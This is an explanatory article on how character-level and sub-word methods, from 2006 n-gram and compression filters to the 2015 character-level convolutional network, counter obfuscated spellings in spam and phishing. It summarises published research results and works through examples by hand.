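# Character-level neural models against obfuscated spam and phishing text

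## How word-based filters read a message, and how altered spelling defeats them

A spam filter separates unwanted messages from wanted ones. Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, usually advertising. Phishing messages pretend to come from a bank, an employer or a delivery firm to get a password or a payment from the reader. Filters judge both largely by their words, so senders alter the words. They write "v1agra" for "viagra", or replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one of the same shape. This is called obfuscation, which means any change that leaves a text readable to a person but causes a filter to misread it.

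One defence against altered spelling is a character-level model, which reads a message as a sequence of characters or bytes and has no list of words. To such a model, "v1agra" still shares five of its six characters with "viagra". Spam researchers tried the idea on fragments of words in 2006, and neural networks that read text letter by letter followed from about 2015. Senders still use the trick, and *ReCAST* (2026), a method for training classifiers of mobile text messages, deals with those who rewrite risky expressions into readable variants. How much a character-level model can help depends on how badly altered spelling affects a word-based filter, which is easiest to see in the simplest such filter.

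### From word counts to a spam probability

Naive Bayes filtering starts from two piles of old mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. The program counts how many messages in each pile contain a given word *w*. Bayes' rule then converts the two frequencies into the probability that a new message containing the word is spam:

$$P(\text{spam}\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})\,P(\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{spam})\,P(\text{spam})+P(w\mid\text{legitimate})\,P(\text{legitimate})}$$

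Suppose "Viagra" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 1 of 1,000 legitimate ones. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely beforehand, the prior probabilities cancel, and the probability that a message containing the word is spam is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.001), or about 99.5%. The word raises the odds of spam from 1:1 to 200:1. "V1agra" does not appear in the filter's training messages, so it has no counts and leaves the probability at 50%.

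When a message contains several words, the filter multiplies their effects as if the words occurred independently. The method is called "naive" because that assumption is false, but it works well in practice. Suppose "meeting" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones in the same invented mailbox, so it divides the odds of spam by ten. A message with both "viagra" and "meeting" then has odds of 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of being spam. If a spammer changes one letter to make "v1agra", the filter counts only "meeting". The odds fall to 1 to 10, or about 9%, and the message goes to the inbox.

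The method drew wide attention after Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a version tuned on one programmer's mail, with about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. It counted each occurrence of a word in legitimate mail twice, to reduce the number of legitimate messages marked as spam. It scored each message using only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from 0.5, and classed the message as spam if the combined probability exceeded 0.9. A word the filter had not seen before got a probability of 0.4, on the reasoning that spam words tend to be familiar. An unknown spelling therefore counts slightly in the spammer's favour, but 0.4 is so close to neutral that the word will seldom be among the fifteen used.

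Recall is the share of spam or phishing messages that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. In Graham's collection, a rule that looked only for the word "click" had a recall of 79.7% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. His statistical filter did far better. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports a month in which the filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spams, and a running total of five false positives among roughly 7,740 legitimate messages. Graham did not trust the false positive figure because the sample was so small, but he cared more about false positives than missed spam, since for most users losing a real message is about ten times worse than receiving a spam.

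### A million spellings

Listing a word's known variants is not a workable fix because the list grows too fast. If each of the six letters in "viagra" has five readable forms, the word has 5⁶ = 15,625 spellings, not counting those that insert characters or split the word. In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), Brian Hayes discussed a web page that counted the possible substitutes for each letter, including twelve for the "i", and arrived at 62,424 spellings. Allowing for punctuation, spaces and doubled letters, Hayes estimated the readable total at a million or more.

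Some alterations also interfere with the step before counting, in which the filter splits the text into words. The first version of Graham's filter treated letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs as parts of words and every other character as a separator, so "v1agra" is a single unfamiliar word, but "v!agra" splits into "v" and "agra". *A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* quotes a real spam that offers "Vi.agr.a" and other "medica.tions". Both spellings are rare or absent in the messages used to train a word filter, but a filter that checks sequences shorter than a word can still match the letters "medica".

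| Kind of obfuscation | Example | What the word filter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "acount" for "account" | A different word, perhaps one with no counts |
| Digit or symbol for a letter | "v1agra" | A new word, or fragments if the symbol ends a word |
| Inserted or removed spaces | "v i a g r a" | Six one-letter words |
| Homoglyph (a look-alike with a different code) | "pаypal" with a Cyrillic "а" | A new word that looks identical to the old one on screen |
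| Invisible character | "password" with a zero-width character after "pass" | A new word, or two halves |
| Emoji in place of a word | "Claim your 💰 today" | No word for money at all |

It is hard to say how often senders use each kind. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) examined 984 spam emails from 2003 to 2018 and found 186 with characters hidden from the recipient inside spam-like words. The researchers chose the emails to cover a range of years, lengths and degrees of concealment, so this proportion is not an estimate for spam in general. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails that people had reported to a French organisation in 2024. HTML tags split words in 16 of them, and only one used look-alike letters. The study's ten categories did not include plain misspellings or digits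 in place of letters, so the most common tricks of the 2000s went uncounted. The most frequent technique, used in 47% of the emails, was to put the text in an image, which neither a word filter nor a character-level model can read unless another program first extracts the text.

### Graham's reply: misspellings are evidence too

Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, argued that altered spelling backfires. A filter that keeps learning treats "V1agra" as another word, one that legitimate correspondents almost never write. In Graham's own filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had one of 0.9998. Graham noted that the gap would be smaller for most people, since few others receive so much legitimate mail about spam. Splitting words did not help either, since a lone "S" in the subject line had a spam probability of 0.9427. To benefit from misspellings, a spammer would have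 to be the first to use nearly all of them, and a spammer who failed would only teach the filter the new forms.

The spellings that Hayes found in real mail support this, at least for the mid-2000s. Hayes read about 10,000 spams and found only 113 spellings of "Viagra". In three years' worth of spam, 88,324 messages, "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times, and the correct spelling was even more common. Hayes's filter sent nearly all of these messages to the junk folder. Spammers were reusing a small stock of variants, which a learning filter can learn to recognize. A sender who generated a new spelling for every message would escape it. Hayes found three spellings from June 2006 that looked like the output of a program doing this ("VtAGGjRA" was one) and nothing similar afterwards. Graham's reply therefore depends a good deal on spammers reusing their spellings. It also depends on the rest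 of the message, because Graham's filter read headers and links as well and seldom had to classify a message by a disguised word alone.

Wittel and Wu came to much the same view of misspelling in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004). They argued that most simple tricks fail because most of what they produce occurs only in spam. They sorted attacks into four groups: tokenization attacks, which split words up; obfuscation, which in their narrower sense covers encodings and letter substitution; weak statistical attacks, which add random text; and strong statistical attacks, which add text that the filter is likely to classify as legitimate.

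Their experiment tested added words rather than altered spelling. They took a very short spam advertising a spyware remover, appended between 10 and 400 random words, and ran 1,000 versions at each length through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. CRM114 caught every version. When the added text was 100 common English words, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. Random dictionary words were much less effective, and SpamBayes classified none of the versions with 100 of them as legitimate.

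Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports the main criticism, that the test messages had minimal headers, where most Bayesian filters find much of their evidence. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Meyer (2004), a SpamBayes developer, reran the common-word test and found that 319 of 1,000 versions passed with only 50 added words, while none had passed at that length in Wittel and Wu's experiment. But Meyer's starting message scored 0.93, against 1.0 in the original experiment, so the added words had less to overcome. Neither experiment measured how well altered spelling works, but they do show that changing the evidence in a message can get it past a filter. A misspelling removes incriminating evidence, while padding adds innocent evidence, as "meeting" did in the invented example.

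Retraining worked well enough that spammers abandoned one technique and moved to the next, according to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review of the field.

### Tokens, word pieces and bytes

Unfamiliar spellings hurt neural networks in a different way. A network works on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which the model looks up in its vocabulary. Each token there has an ID number and a vector, a learned list of values that represents the token in all later calculations. If the tokens are whole words, every word missing from the vocabulary is replaced by the same placeholder, the unknown token or UNK. "V1agra", a rare surname and a typo then all get the same vector. More training cannot separate them while the vocabulary stays the same, so Graham's remedy of learning each new misspelling does not work here.

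Most current language models avoid this by using word pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual algorithms build a vocabulary according to frequency in training text, so common words get their own token and rarer words break into several. Byte-pair encoding, one widespread method, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

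A misspelled word now produces something other than UNK, but the result can mislead. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, traced this in BERT, a Google language model that many text classifiers build on. "Nature" is a single token. For the misspelling "natuee", the tokenizer finds the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, "nat", then repeats the search on the rest, finding "ue" and "e". The vectors of these three pieces, combined, do not resemble the vector for "nature". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives an example with one missing letter, in which "development" is one token but "develoment" becomes "de", "vel" and "oment".

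Kumar and colleagues also measured how much altered spelling lowers BERT's performance. They replaced a share of the characters in film reviews with neighbours on the keyboard, in both the training and test texts, and had BERT judge whether each review was favourable. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances misses against false alarms, fell from 0.93 on clean text to 0.79 with 5% of characters replaced and 0.62 with 10%. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, whole-word tokens did worse than word pieces. With 10% of characters replaced, the correlation with human ratings was 0.41 for whole words and 0.65 for word pieces. That comparison is a little unfair to whole words, because BERT had learned its vocabulary as word pieces and the whole-word version also did worse on clean text.

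Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found the same weakness in newer models. At equal rates of corruption, replacing characters disturbed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words. Part of that gap arises because replacing 10% of characters affects about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects only 10%. The tokenizer also matters. Models that shared one diverged much less under character noise than models with different ones, and a model that read characters directly held up well. The noise in these tests was random, but a spammer can choose which letters to change, and will presumably choose those in the words that identify the message as spam.

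Homoglyphs and invisible characters work through the way computers store text. The Unicode standard assigns every character a number, its code point. Latin "a" is U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" is U+0430, and nothing about the two numbers shows that the letters look the same. UTF-8, the usual way to store code points, turns each into one to four bytes. The Latin letter is the single byte 61 (in hexadecimal), and the Cyrillic one is the pair D0 B0. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), a study of traffic through residential proxies, quotes a spam email whose password begins with the bytes F0 9D 9F BF, which encode U+1D7FF, a "9" meant for mathematical notation. An invisible character such as U+200C also has a code point and bytes, but nothing appears on the screen. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) mentions that the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of characters that people commonly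 confuse. A filter can use this list to turn many look-alikes back into plain letters before it reads the message.

Since a byte has only 256 possible values, a tokenizer that includes all of them can represent any Unicode character and never needs UNK. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers. The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer was substantially more robust to altered text than those with standard word-piece tokenizers. So was the model with TokenMonster, which uses learned pieces but looks ahead to revise where it splits the text, so this robustness doesn't require a byte-level tokenizer. All fourteen models struggled with Unicode styling such as letters inside circles.

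### Deliberate errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model give the wrong answer. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds the usual condition that people should not easily notice the change. Spam does not have to meet this condition, because a reader may well notice the digit in "v1agra" and still understand the offer.

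Adversarial training adds such examples, with their correct labels, to the model's training data. It resembles Graham's retraining, except that the defender makes up the misspellings in advance instead of waiting for spammers to send them, so it is only as good as the defender's guesses about what they will send. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) tested it against look-alike characters, along with two other defences: rules that restore the original letters, and character vectors built from the characters' shapes. The shapes matter because neural language models have no built-in information about which characters look alike. A network that reads single characters commonly starts with random values for each one, so before training the values for "1" are no more likely to resemble those for "i" than those for "q".

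## A 2006 spam filter that matched fragments of words

A filter can recognise part of a disguised word without a neural network if it looks up pieces of words instead of whole ones. *Spam filters* (2003), an early comparison of the two approaches, found that statistics on characters worked better than statistics on words. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley of Tufts University took the idea further in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space*, with a technique from biology. Geneticists need to recognise related genes after mutations have replaced, added or deleted letters in a DNA sequence, and spammers alter words such as "viagra" in much the same way. The researchers entered their filter in a public competition in 2006.

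They doubted Graham's claim that a filter can keep up with new misspellings, because spam from the previous year's competition contained hundreds of variants of "viagra" alone. Spammers can create even more variants by removing the space between any two words, and a dictionary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion such pairs.

### Fragments that survive an altered spelling

A character n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive characters (Sculley and colleagues use the biologists' word, "k-mer"). The runs overlap, so "viagra" contains four 3-grams, and changing one letter leaves some of them intact.

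| Spelling | 3-grams | Shared with "viagra" | 3-grams without their middle character |
|---|---|---|---|
| viagra | via, iag, agr, gra | 4 | va, ig, ar, ga |
| viaggra | via, iag, agg, ggr, gra | 3 | va, ig, ag, gr, ga |
| v1agra | v1a, 1ag, agr, gra | 2 | va, 1g, ar, ga |
| v.i.a.g.r.a | v.i, .i., i.a, .a., a.g, .g., g.r, .r., r.a | 0 | vi, .., ia, .., ag, .., gr, .., ra |

Putting dots between all the letters of a word breaks up every 3-gram in it. The filter therefore also stores each fragment with one character removed, which in the competition version is always the second. "V.i" becomes "vi" and "i.a" becomes "ia", so the dotted spelling produces all five 2-grams of "viagra". Since the filter also stores ordinary 2-grams, these match what it learned from the plain spelling. The same deletion handles a substituted character, because "v1a" and "via" both become "va".

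The biologists' methods allow a gap anywhere in a fragment, which produces many more fragments to store. Deleting only at a fixed position at most doubles the number. Sculley and colleagues compared fixed and movable wildcards on spam and found that the fixed ones did just as well.

The trick fails if a spammer puts two dashes between adjacent letters, because deleting one dash leaves the other and no fragment longer than a single letter survives. Short fragments are also weak evidence. "Agr" occurs in "agree" and "ag" in "manager", so a filter that treated either as a sign of spam would flag a lot of office mail. Longer fragments are more distinctive but less likely to survive an alteration. The Tufts group entered four versions of the filter, all with a minimum fragment length of two characters and with maximum lengths ranging from four to seven.

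### Learning a weight for each fragment

The filter records only whether a fragment occurs in a message, not where or how often. Ignoring counts may give some protection against padding with innocent words, the attack that Wittel and Wu tested. There are about 4.3 billion possible 4-grams of single-byte characters, but a message of 3,000 characters contains fewer than 3,000 of them, so the program stores only the fragments present. It then scales the values so their squares add up to 1, which stops long messages from outweighing short ones.

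A perceptron, a simple learning algorithm from 1958, turns these values into a decision. Every fragment has a weight, initially zero. The score of a message is the sum of its fragments' values multiplied by their weights, and a positive score means spam. An ordinary perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake. The version that Sculley and colleagues used, the perceptron with margins, also changes them after a correct answer if the score was too close to zero. With *x* for the message's values, *w* for the weights, and *y* equal to +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the rule is:

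$$\text{if } y\,(w\cdot x)<\tau,\quad\text{then } w\leftarrow w+\eta\,y\,x$$

The group set the margin τ to 100 and the step size η to 0.1. If a spam message has 400 distinct fragments, each has the value 1/√400, or 0.05, and one update raises each fragment's weight by 0.005. A single update can change any message's score by at most 0.1, so the filter has to train on at least its first thousand messages before any message's score can exceed the margin.

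Over thousands of such steps, drug advertisements raise the weight of "agr", and messages containing "agree" lower it. The weight of a fragment such as ".g." mostly rises. The filter learns from the disguise, as Graham's did, but what it learns from one dotted word can help with another that it has never seen.

### Results at the TREC spam track

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations of search and filtering software. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes how the conference's spam track replayed collections of mail in order of arrival. The filter scored a message, was given the correct label, and went on to the next. In a harder version, the labels arrived several hundred messages late on average, as they would from a person who reads mail in batches. Nine groups took part.

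The main measure was (1−ROCA)%, the area above a curve that plots the spam a filter catches against the legitimate mail it wrongly flags. It equals the chance, in percent, that the filter rates a randomly chosen legitimate message as more spam-like than a randomly chosen spam message. Guessing gives 50, and 0.03 means that the filter ranks three pairs in 10,000 in the wrong order. The measure covers all possible thresholds, so it does not give the recall at any particular false positive rate.

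| Mail, with immediate feedback | Four Tufts filters | Median given by Sculley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 2006 | 0.002–0.005 | 0.03 |
| English, 2006 | 0.041–0.060 | 0.3 |
| One user's private mail (MrX2) | 0.063–0.095 | 0.1 |
| Second private collection (SB2) | 0.320–0.390 | 0.3 |
| Public collection from the 2005 track | 0.017–0.020 | 0.4 |

Sculley and colleagues warned against relying on the excellent Chinese results, because many filters had done very well on that collection, which suggested that it might be a flawed benchmark. Its legitimate messages came from a mailing list and its spam from a spam trap, an address that exists to attract spam. The organisers edited both to remove obvious differences, but in a trial run Cormack still found the collection "quite easy to classify". Sculley and colleagues also suggested a more favourable explanation, that a short run of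 characters carries more information in Chinese than in a phonetic script, but they had no other Chinese mail to test it on.

On SB2 the filters were no better than the median the group reported. They compare better in Cormack's complete table, where the median for SB2 across all 32 runs is about 0.58 and the best Tufts filter ranks fourth among the nine groups. That filter was still well behind the winner's 0.125. Sculley and colleagues could not explain the drop because they had not seen the private mail.

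When the four 2006 collections were pooled, Tufts came second under immediate feedback, with 0.037 to the leader's 0.030, and first under delayed feedback, with 0.108 to the next group's 0.167. But Tufts came first on only one individual collection, the Chinese mail, so that collection may account for much of the pooled result.

A token-based filter performed best overall under immediate feedback. Virus Bulletin's *OSBF-Lua* (2007) attributes its success to features built from pairs of words, a way of selecting the useful ones, and a training method that gave extra weight to message headers, all used together. A filter evidently did not need to read characters to do well on this mail.

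The four competition versions of the Tufts filter read up to 200,000 characters of each raw message, including headers and attachments. Two of them ran out of memory on the English mail. When the group cut the limit to the first 3,000 characters, the memory problem disappeared and every version improved, possibly because headers come first in an email and make up a larger share of a shortened message. The version with the shortest fragments improved from 0.062 to 0.040 on English mail. The group did not decode the messages, so any text that a sender had encoded for transmission reached the filter still encoded.

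None of these results measures resistance to obfuscation directly. The track used whole mail streams, in which disguised words appeared alongside plain ones, and nobody scored the disguised messages separately. A filter could do well using headers, links and ordinary words. The deleted character also may not have helped much. *Relaxed Online SVMs*, the Tufts entry for the following year's track, used 4-grams without deletions because these had given "consistently best results on spam data".

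### Filters built from compression programs

The best filter in the 2005 track also processed characters. Andrej Bratko and Bogdan Filipič, of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, had built it from a text compression method. After a test of 53 filters on 318,482 messages, Cormack (2006) singled out the technique in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* as particularly worthy of further study.

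A compression program predicts each character from the ones before it and gives likely characters short codes. A character with probability *p* ideally takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 8 bits for 1/256. To make a filter, one trains a model on spam and another on legitimate mail, then checks which of them needs fewer bits for a new message. Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006), in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, define the cost of a message *d* under class *c* as an average per character:

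$$\text{cost}_c(d)=-\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{i=1}^{|d|}\log_2 P_c(d_i\mid d_{i-6}\dots d_{i-1})$$

Their main method, prediction by partial matching (PPM), predicts each character from the longest preceding context it has seen before, up to six characters. Suppose that in past spam "viag" came before "r" nine times and before "g" once. PPM subtracts half an occurrence from each count, giving "r" a probability of 85% and "g" 5%. It keeps the remaining 10% for characters it has never seen after "viag", and divides that among them according to the shorter context "iag". An unexpected symbol takes extra bits to encode, but the following letters soon form a familiar context again. Sculley and colleagues point out that PPM implicitly uses much the same fragments as their own filter.

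Bratko and colleagues improved the method by updating each model as it processes the message being classified. They give the example of a researcher who receives a lot of drug spam and then a legitimate email about drug discovery. The model of legitimate mail assigns a low probability to the first "drugs" but a higher one to the tenth, so each repetition counts less against the email. On the public mail from 2005, this change halved PPM's (1−ROCA)% from 0.038 to 0.019. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, PPM and a second compression method missed 1.2% to 1.8% of the spam, compared with 2.6% to 6.9% for six established filters.

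The same study comes closer than the TREC results to isolating the effect of altered text. The researchers replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters in the subject and body of every message in a collection of about 6,000, then compared the compression filters with Bogofilter, which uses word tokens. The compression filters still performed respectably at 20%, when a person could hardly read the messages. Their advantage over Bogofilter was greatest when all headers except the subject were removed, leaving little but the damaged text to classify. With full headers, PPM even improved slightly at 5%, perhaps because the noise in the text increased the influence of the headers.

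This test damaged legitimate messages as well as spam, so the filters could not use damage as evidence of spam, which made the test harder than filtering real spam. It was also easier in one respect, because the errors were random rather than aimed at the words that suggest spam.

Compression took a lot of memory. PPM used about 800 MB in these experiments, and when that ran out, the program discarded half its training data and rebuilt the model from the more recent mail.

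### Words and fragments on the same mail

Kanaris, Kanaris and Stamatatos (2006), in *Spam Detection Using Character N-Grams*, compared fragments with words on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. They took the 4,000 most frequent n-grams of a given length and ranked them by how well each separated spam from legitimate mail. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, on the best ones. With 3,500 4-grams, it caught 98.5% of the spam, and 99.6% of the messages it flagged were spam. The earlier word-based methods they listed caught at most 89.6% of the spam.

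These figures imply that the filter blocked about two legitimate messages. Whether that matters depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to let spam through. Kanaris and colleagues weighted the errors accordingly, then divided the total without a filter by the total with theirs. If both errors count equally, the ratio is 52.75, against 8.60 for the best word-based method. If losing a message is 999 times worse, as it might be when a filter deletes mail without telling anyone, the ratio falls to 0.25 and the user would be better off with no filter. A word-based naive Bayes filter scored 2.86 in that case because it blocked no legitimate messages, though it caught only 64% of the spam.

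The gain may not come from the fragments alone, because the word-based methods in the comparison also used other classifiers and at most 700 features. Bratko and colleagues provide some support for fragments. On Ling-Spam, their compression filters and a suffix-tree filter, all working below the word level, beat every word-based method they compared, including support vector machines.

But the researchers also tested two collections in which numbers replaced the words, so that spelling could not help, and the compression filters still beat nearly all the others. They attributed this to context, because a compression model takes into account what comes before each word, while most word filters treat words as independent. Context, rather than misspelling, probably explains some of the advantage on ordinary mail too.

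### Restoring the original spelling

The alternative is to undo the disguise and pass the result to an ordinary word filter, which later work also does for Unicode look-alikes. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, treated the visible text as a distorted copy of the words the spammer intended. A hidden Markov model moves through a series of unseen states, producing visible symbols as it goes. Their model had 110,919 states, which represented letters of the words in a 45,475-word dictionary.

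At each step the model can move to the next letter and print a character, stay on the same letter and print an extra one, or skip a letter without printing anything. These moves cover substitution, insertion and deletion. For "m0rt*gage" the model prints "0" for "o", then stays on "t" for an extra step to print the asterisk. The program searches for the sequence of words and the spacing most likely to have produced the text.

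Lee and Ng had only 160 lines of hand-corrected spam for training, too few to contain every substitution. So they used how alike two characters look and sound to estimate how likely one is to stand for the other. The Tufts filter had no information about these similarities.

The model restored 796 of 849 disguised words in real spam, or 93.8%. It also restored 59 of 60 variants of "viagra", missing only "viaverga", which became "via verge". Its mistakes show the risk of restricting output to dictionary words. One garbled line became "luckily for you the cuban guarantee", and some undisguised words were changed too, such as "caliphate", which became "calibrate". When Lee and Ng let the model spell out unfamiliar words from common letter pairs, it got about half of those right, but accuracy on disguised words fell to 92.0%. They did not run a spam filter on the output, so it is unknown how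 much spam the method would have caught.

Lee and Ng also tried to detect obfuscation without decoding it, which should be useful if disguise is itself a sign of spam. Bratko (2006), in *Fighting spam with data compression models*, thought, like Graham, that any obfuscation must make spam easier to recognise. Lee and Ng found the task surprisingly hard, because ordinary email is also full of typing errors, odd links and emoticons. A classifier that used features such as symbols inside words and the number of words missing from the dictionary was right on 70% of single lines, and a version of the hidden Markov model was right on 84%. This suggests that a disguise the filter has never seen is weaker evidence of spam than Graham and Bratko assumed, though it doesn't refute Graham, whose filter learned particular misspellings rather than misspelling in general.

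Speed was the main obstacle. The program processed 240 characters a second, so a 3,000-character message would take about 12 seconds, but the 2006 spam track allowed an average of two seconds per message. In a 2006 presentation on Virus Bulletin's site, staff at Proofpoint, which sells email filters, called the method accurate but too slow for corporate use. Lee, Jeong and Choi later made the model smaller in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* by merging states that produce visible characters with the same probabilities.

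## The character-level convolutional network of 2015

The filters of 2006 matched fragments that their designers had defined, whereas a convolutional network (CNN) learns its own patterns. It slides small pattern detectors along its input, and training adjusts them until they respond to features that help with the task. CNNs had already worked well on images and speech when *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) applied one to text as a plain sequence of characters. Earlier networks had used characters only to add information about each word, but this one did not use words at all.

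### From characters to numbers

The network has an alphabet of 70 characters: 26 letters, 10 digits, 33 punctuation marks and other symbols, and the newline. (Only 69 are distinct, because the hyphen appears twice in *Crepe*, the code that Zhang published.) The standard version ignores case. Each of these characters becomes a one-hot vector, a list of 70 numbers with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. Spaces and all other characters outside the alphabet become 70 zeros.

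A message therefore becomes a grid with 70 rows and 1,014 columns. Zhang and colleagues thought that 1,014 characters would cover most texts of interest. The network ignores anything beyond that, so a sender could use padding to push part of a message past the limit. The grid stores the text backwards, with the last character first. The examples below keep the normal order, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

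### Six layers of detectors

A detector is a small set of weights. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. For one row of input *g* and a detector *f* of width *k* that moves *d* places at a time, the score at position *y* is:

$$h(y)=\sum_{x=1}^{k} f(x)\,g(y\cdot d-x+c),\qquad c=k-d+1$$

Here *d* is always 1, so the detector moves one character at a time. In the first layer, each detector is seven characters wide and has separate weights for each of the 70 rows. The network adds the scores of all the rows together. Each column contains a single 1, or none if the character is a space, so the total for a seven-character window is the sum of at most seven weights, one for each character that isn't a space. The network then adds a learned constant and replaces any negative result with zero.

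The large version of the network has 1,024 detectors in each layer and the small version has 256. From the second layer on, detectors take the previous layer's scores as input, so they can respond to combinations of patterns. Max-pooling follows the first, second and sixth layers and keeps only the highest of every three neighbouring scores for each detector. Each pooling step cuts the sequence to a third of its length and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. Zhang and colleagues could not train networks of more than six layers without max-pooling.

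| Layer | Detector width | Positions before pooling | Positions after pooling | Characters that each position spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,008 | 336 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 330 | 110 | 33 |
| 3 | 3 | 108 | no pooling | 51 |
| 4 | 3 | 106 | no pooling | 69 |
| 5 | 3 | 104 | no pooling | 87 |
| 6 | 3 | 102 | 34 | 123 |

The final length also follows from a short formula:

$$\frac{1014-96}{27}=34$$

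The 27 comes from three rounds of pooling by three. The 96 is the number of characters lost at the edges, because a detector of width seven has six fewer possible positions than the row has characters. The first layer loses 6 characters. The second loses 6 positions spaced three characters apart, or 18 characters, and the four narrow layers each lose 2 positions spaced nine characters apart, or 72 characters in all. Each of the 34 remaining positions spans 123 characters, about two lines of an email, and starts 27 characters after the one before, so neighbouring spans mostly overlap.

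The large network feeds 34,816 numbers, 1,024 scores for each of 34 positions, into three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The first two layers have 2,048 outputs each, and the last has one for each category, which for a spam filter would be two. During training, the network randomly drops half of the values passing between these layers. This technique, called dropout, discourages it from depending on a few of them. The first fully connected layer alone has about 71 million weights, roughly three quarters of the total. The same detectors run along the whole message, but this layer has separate weights for each of the 34 positions, so it has to learn separately that "viagra" is evidence of spam near the beginning and near the end.

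### One detector worked by hand

Suppose training has produced a detector for "viagra". It has a weight of 1 for "v" in the first place, "i" in the second, and so on through the six letters. All its other weights are 0, including those in the seventh place. The learned constant is −4, so only scores above 4 produce any output.

| Text | Best score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| viagra | 6 | 2 |
| v1agra | 5 | 1 |
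| Niagra | 5 | 1 |
| viaggra | 4 | 0 |
| v.i.a.g.r.a | 1 | 0 |

Replacing one letter lowers the score by one point, so "v1agra" still reaches the next layer as a weaker version of the same signal. This is the main advantage over a word vocabulary. But "niagra", a common misspelling of Niagara, scores just as high. A trained network could avoid that mistake with a negative weight for "n" in the first position, if its training data included enough messages about Niagara Falls.

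An inserted letter does more damage than a replaced one because it shifts all the later letters. "Viaggra" scores 4 and produces no output. Shorter detectors avoid this problem. If one responds to "via" and another to "gra", the second layer can combine them. Pooling often removes the effect of a one-place shift, since the score has a two-in-three chance of staying in the same group of three positions.

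In "v.i.a.g.r.a" no window has more than one letter in the right place. Unlike the Tufts filter, the 2015 network has no built-in deletion rule, so it must learn the dotted form from other examples. It might learn a detector for "v.i.a.g", or a more general one that responds to a full stop in every second place. The general detector would work on dotted words that never appeared in training, but it would also respond to "U.S.A.", and later layers would have to distinguish such abbreviations from obfuscated words.

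### Results on news and reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested the network on eight collections, with between 120,000 and 3.6 million training examples each. The tasks were to sort news articles, encyclopedia entries and questions by subject, and to judge the sentiment of reviews. None of the collections contained spam.

On AG's News, with 120,000 training articles in four subjects, the large network misclassified 12.8% of the test articles, while a simple linear classifier using single words and phrases of up to five words misclassified 7.6%. The network did better at separating favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews. With 3.6 million training examples, its error was 4.9%, compared with 8.0% for a linear classifier using words and phrases. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the older methods remain strong up to several hundred thousand examples and that character-level networks start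 to do better only with several million.

Graham's collection and Ling-Spam were far smaller than that, and on collections like these a network of this size would probably do worse than a filter that counts words. A large email provider would have enough mail.

The network's 4.9% error on Amazon reviews depended on a thesaurus, which the researchers used to create extra training examples by replacing words with synonyms. Without it the error was 5.5%, so the best result drew on knowledge of words, though only during training. On AG's News, a version that distinguished capitals from lower-case letters had an error of 9.9%, so more than half of the gap on that dataset came from the choice of alphabet. Word-level convolutional networks had errors of 5.5% to 6.0% on the Amazon reviews, so most of the gain over counting words and phrases came from the convolutional network, and reading characters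 added at most about half a percentage point.

It is also unclear whether any of that half point came from handling odd spellings. Zhang and colleagues say that "our experiments alone do not show any explicit evidence" that character-level networks are good at identifying unusual character combinations. They do suggest that misspellings and emoticons "may be naturally learnt" by such a network, and they note that its advantage over word-based networks was larger on Amazon reviews, which people write carelessly, than on Yahoo! Answers, where they may take more care. But the two Amazon collections were also at least twice as large, which could explain the difference equally well.

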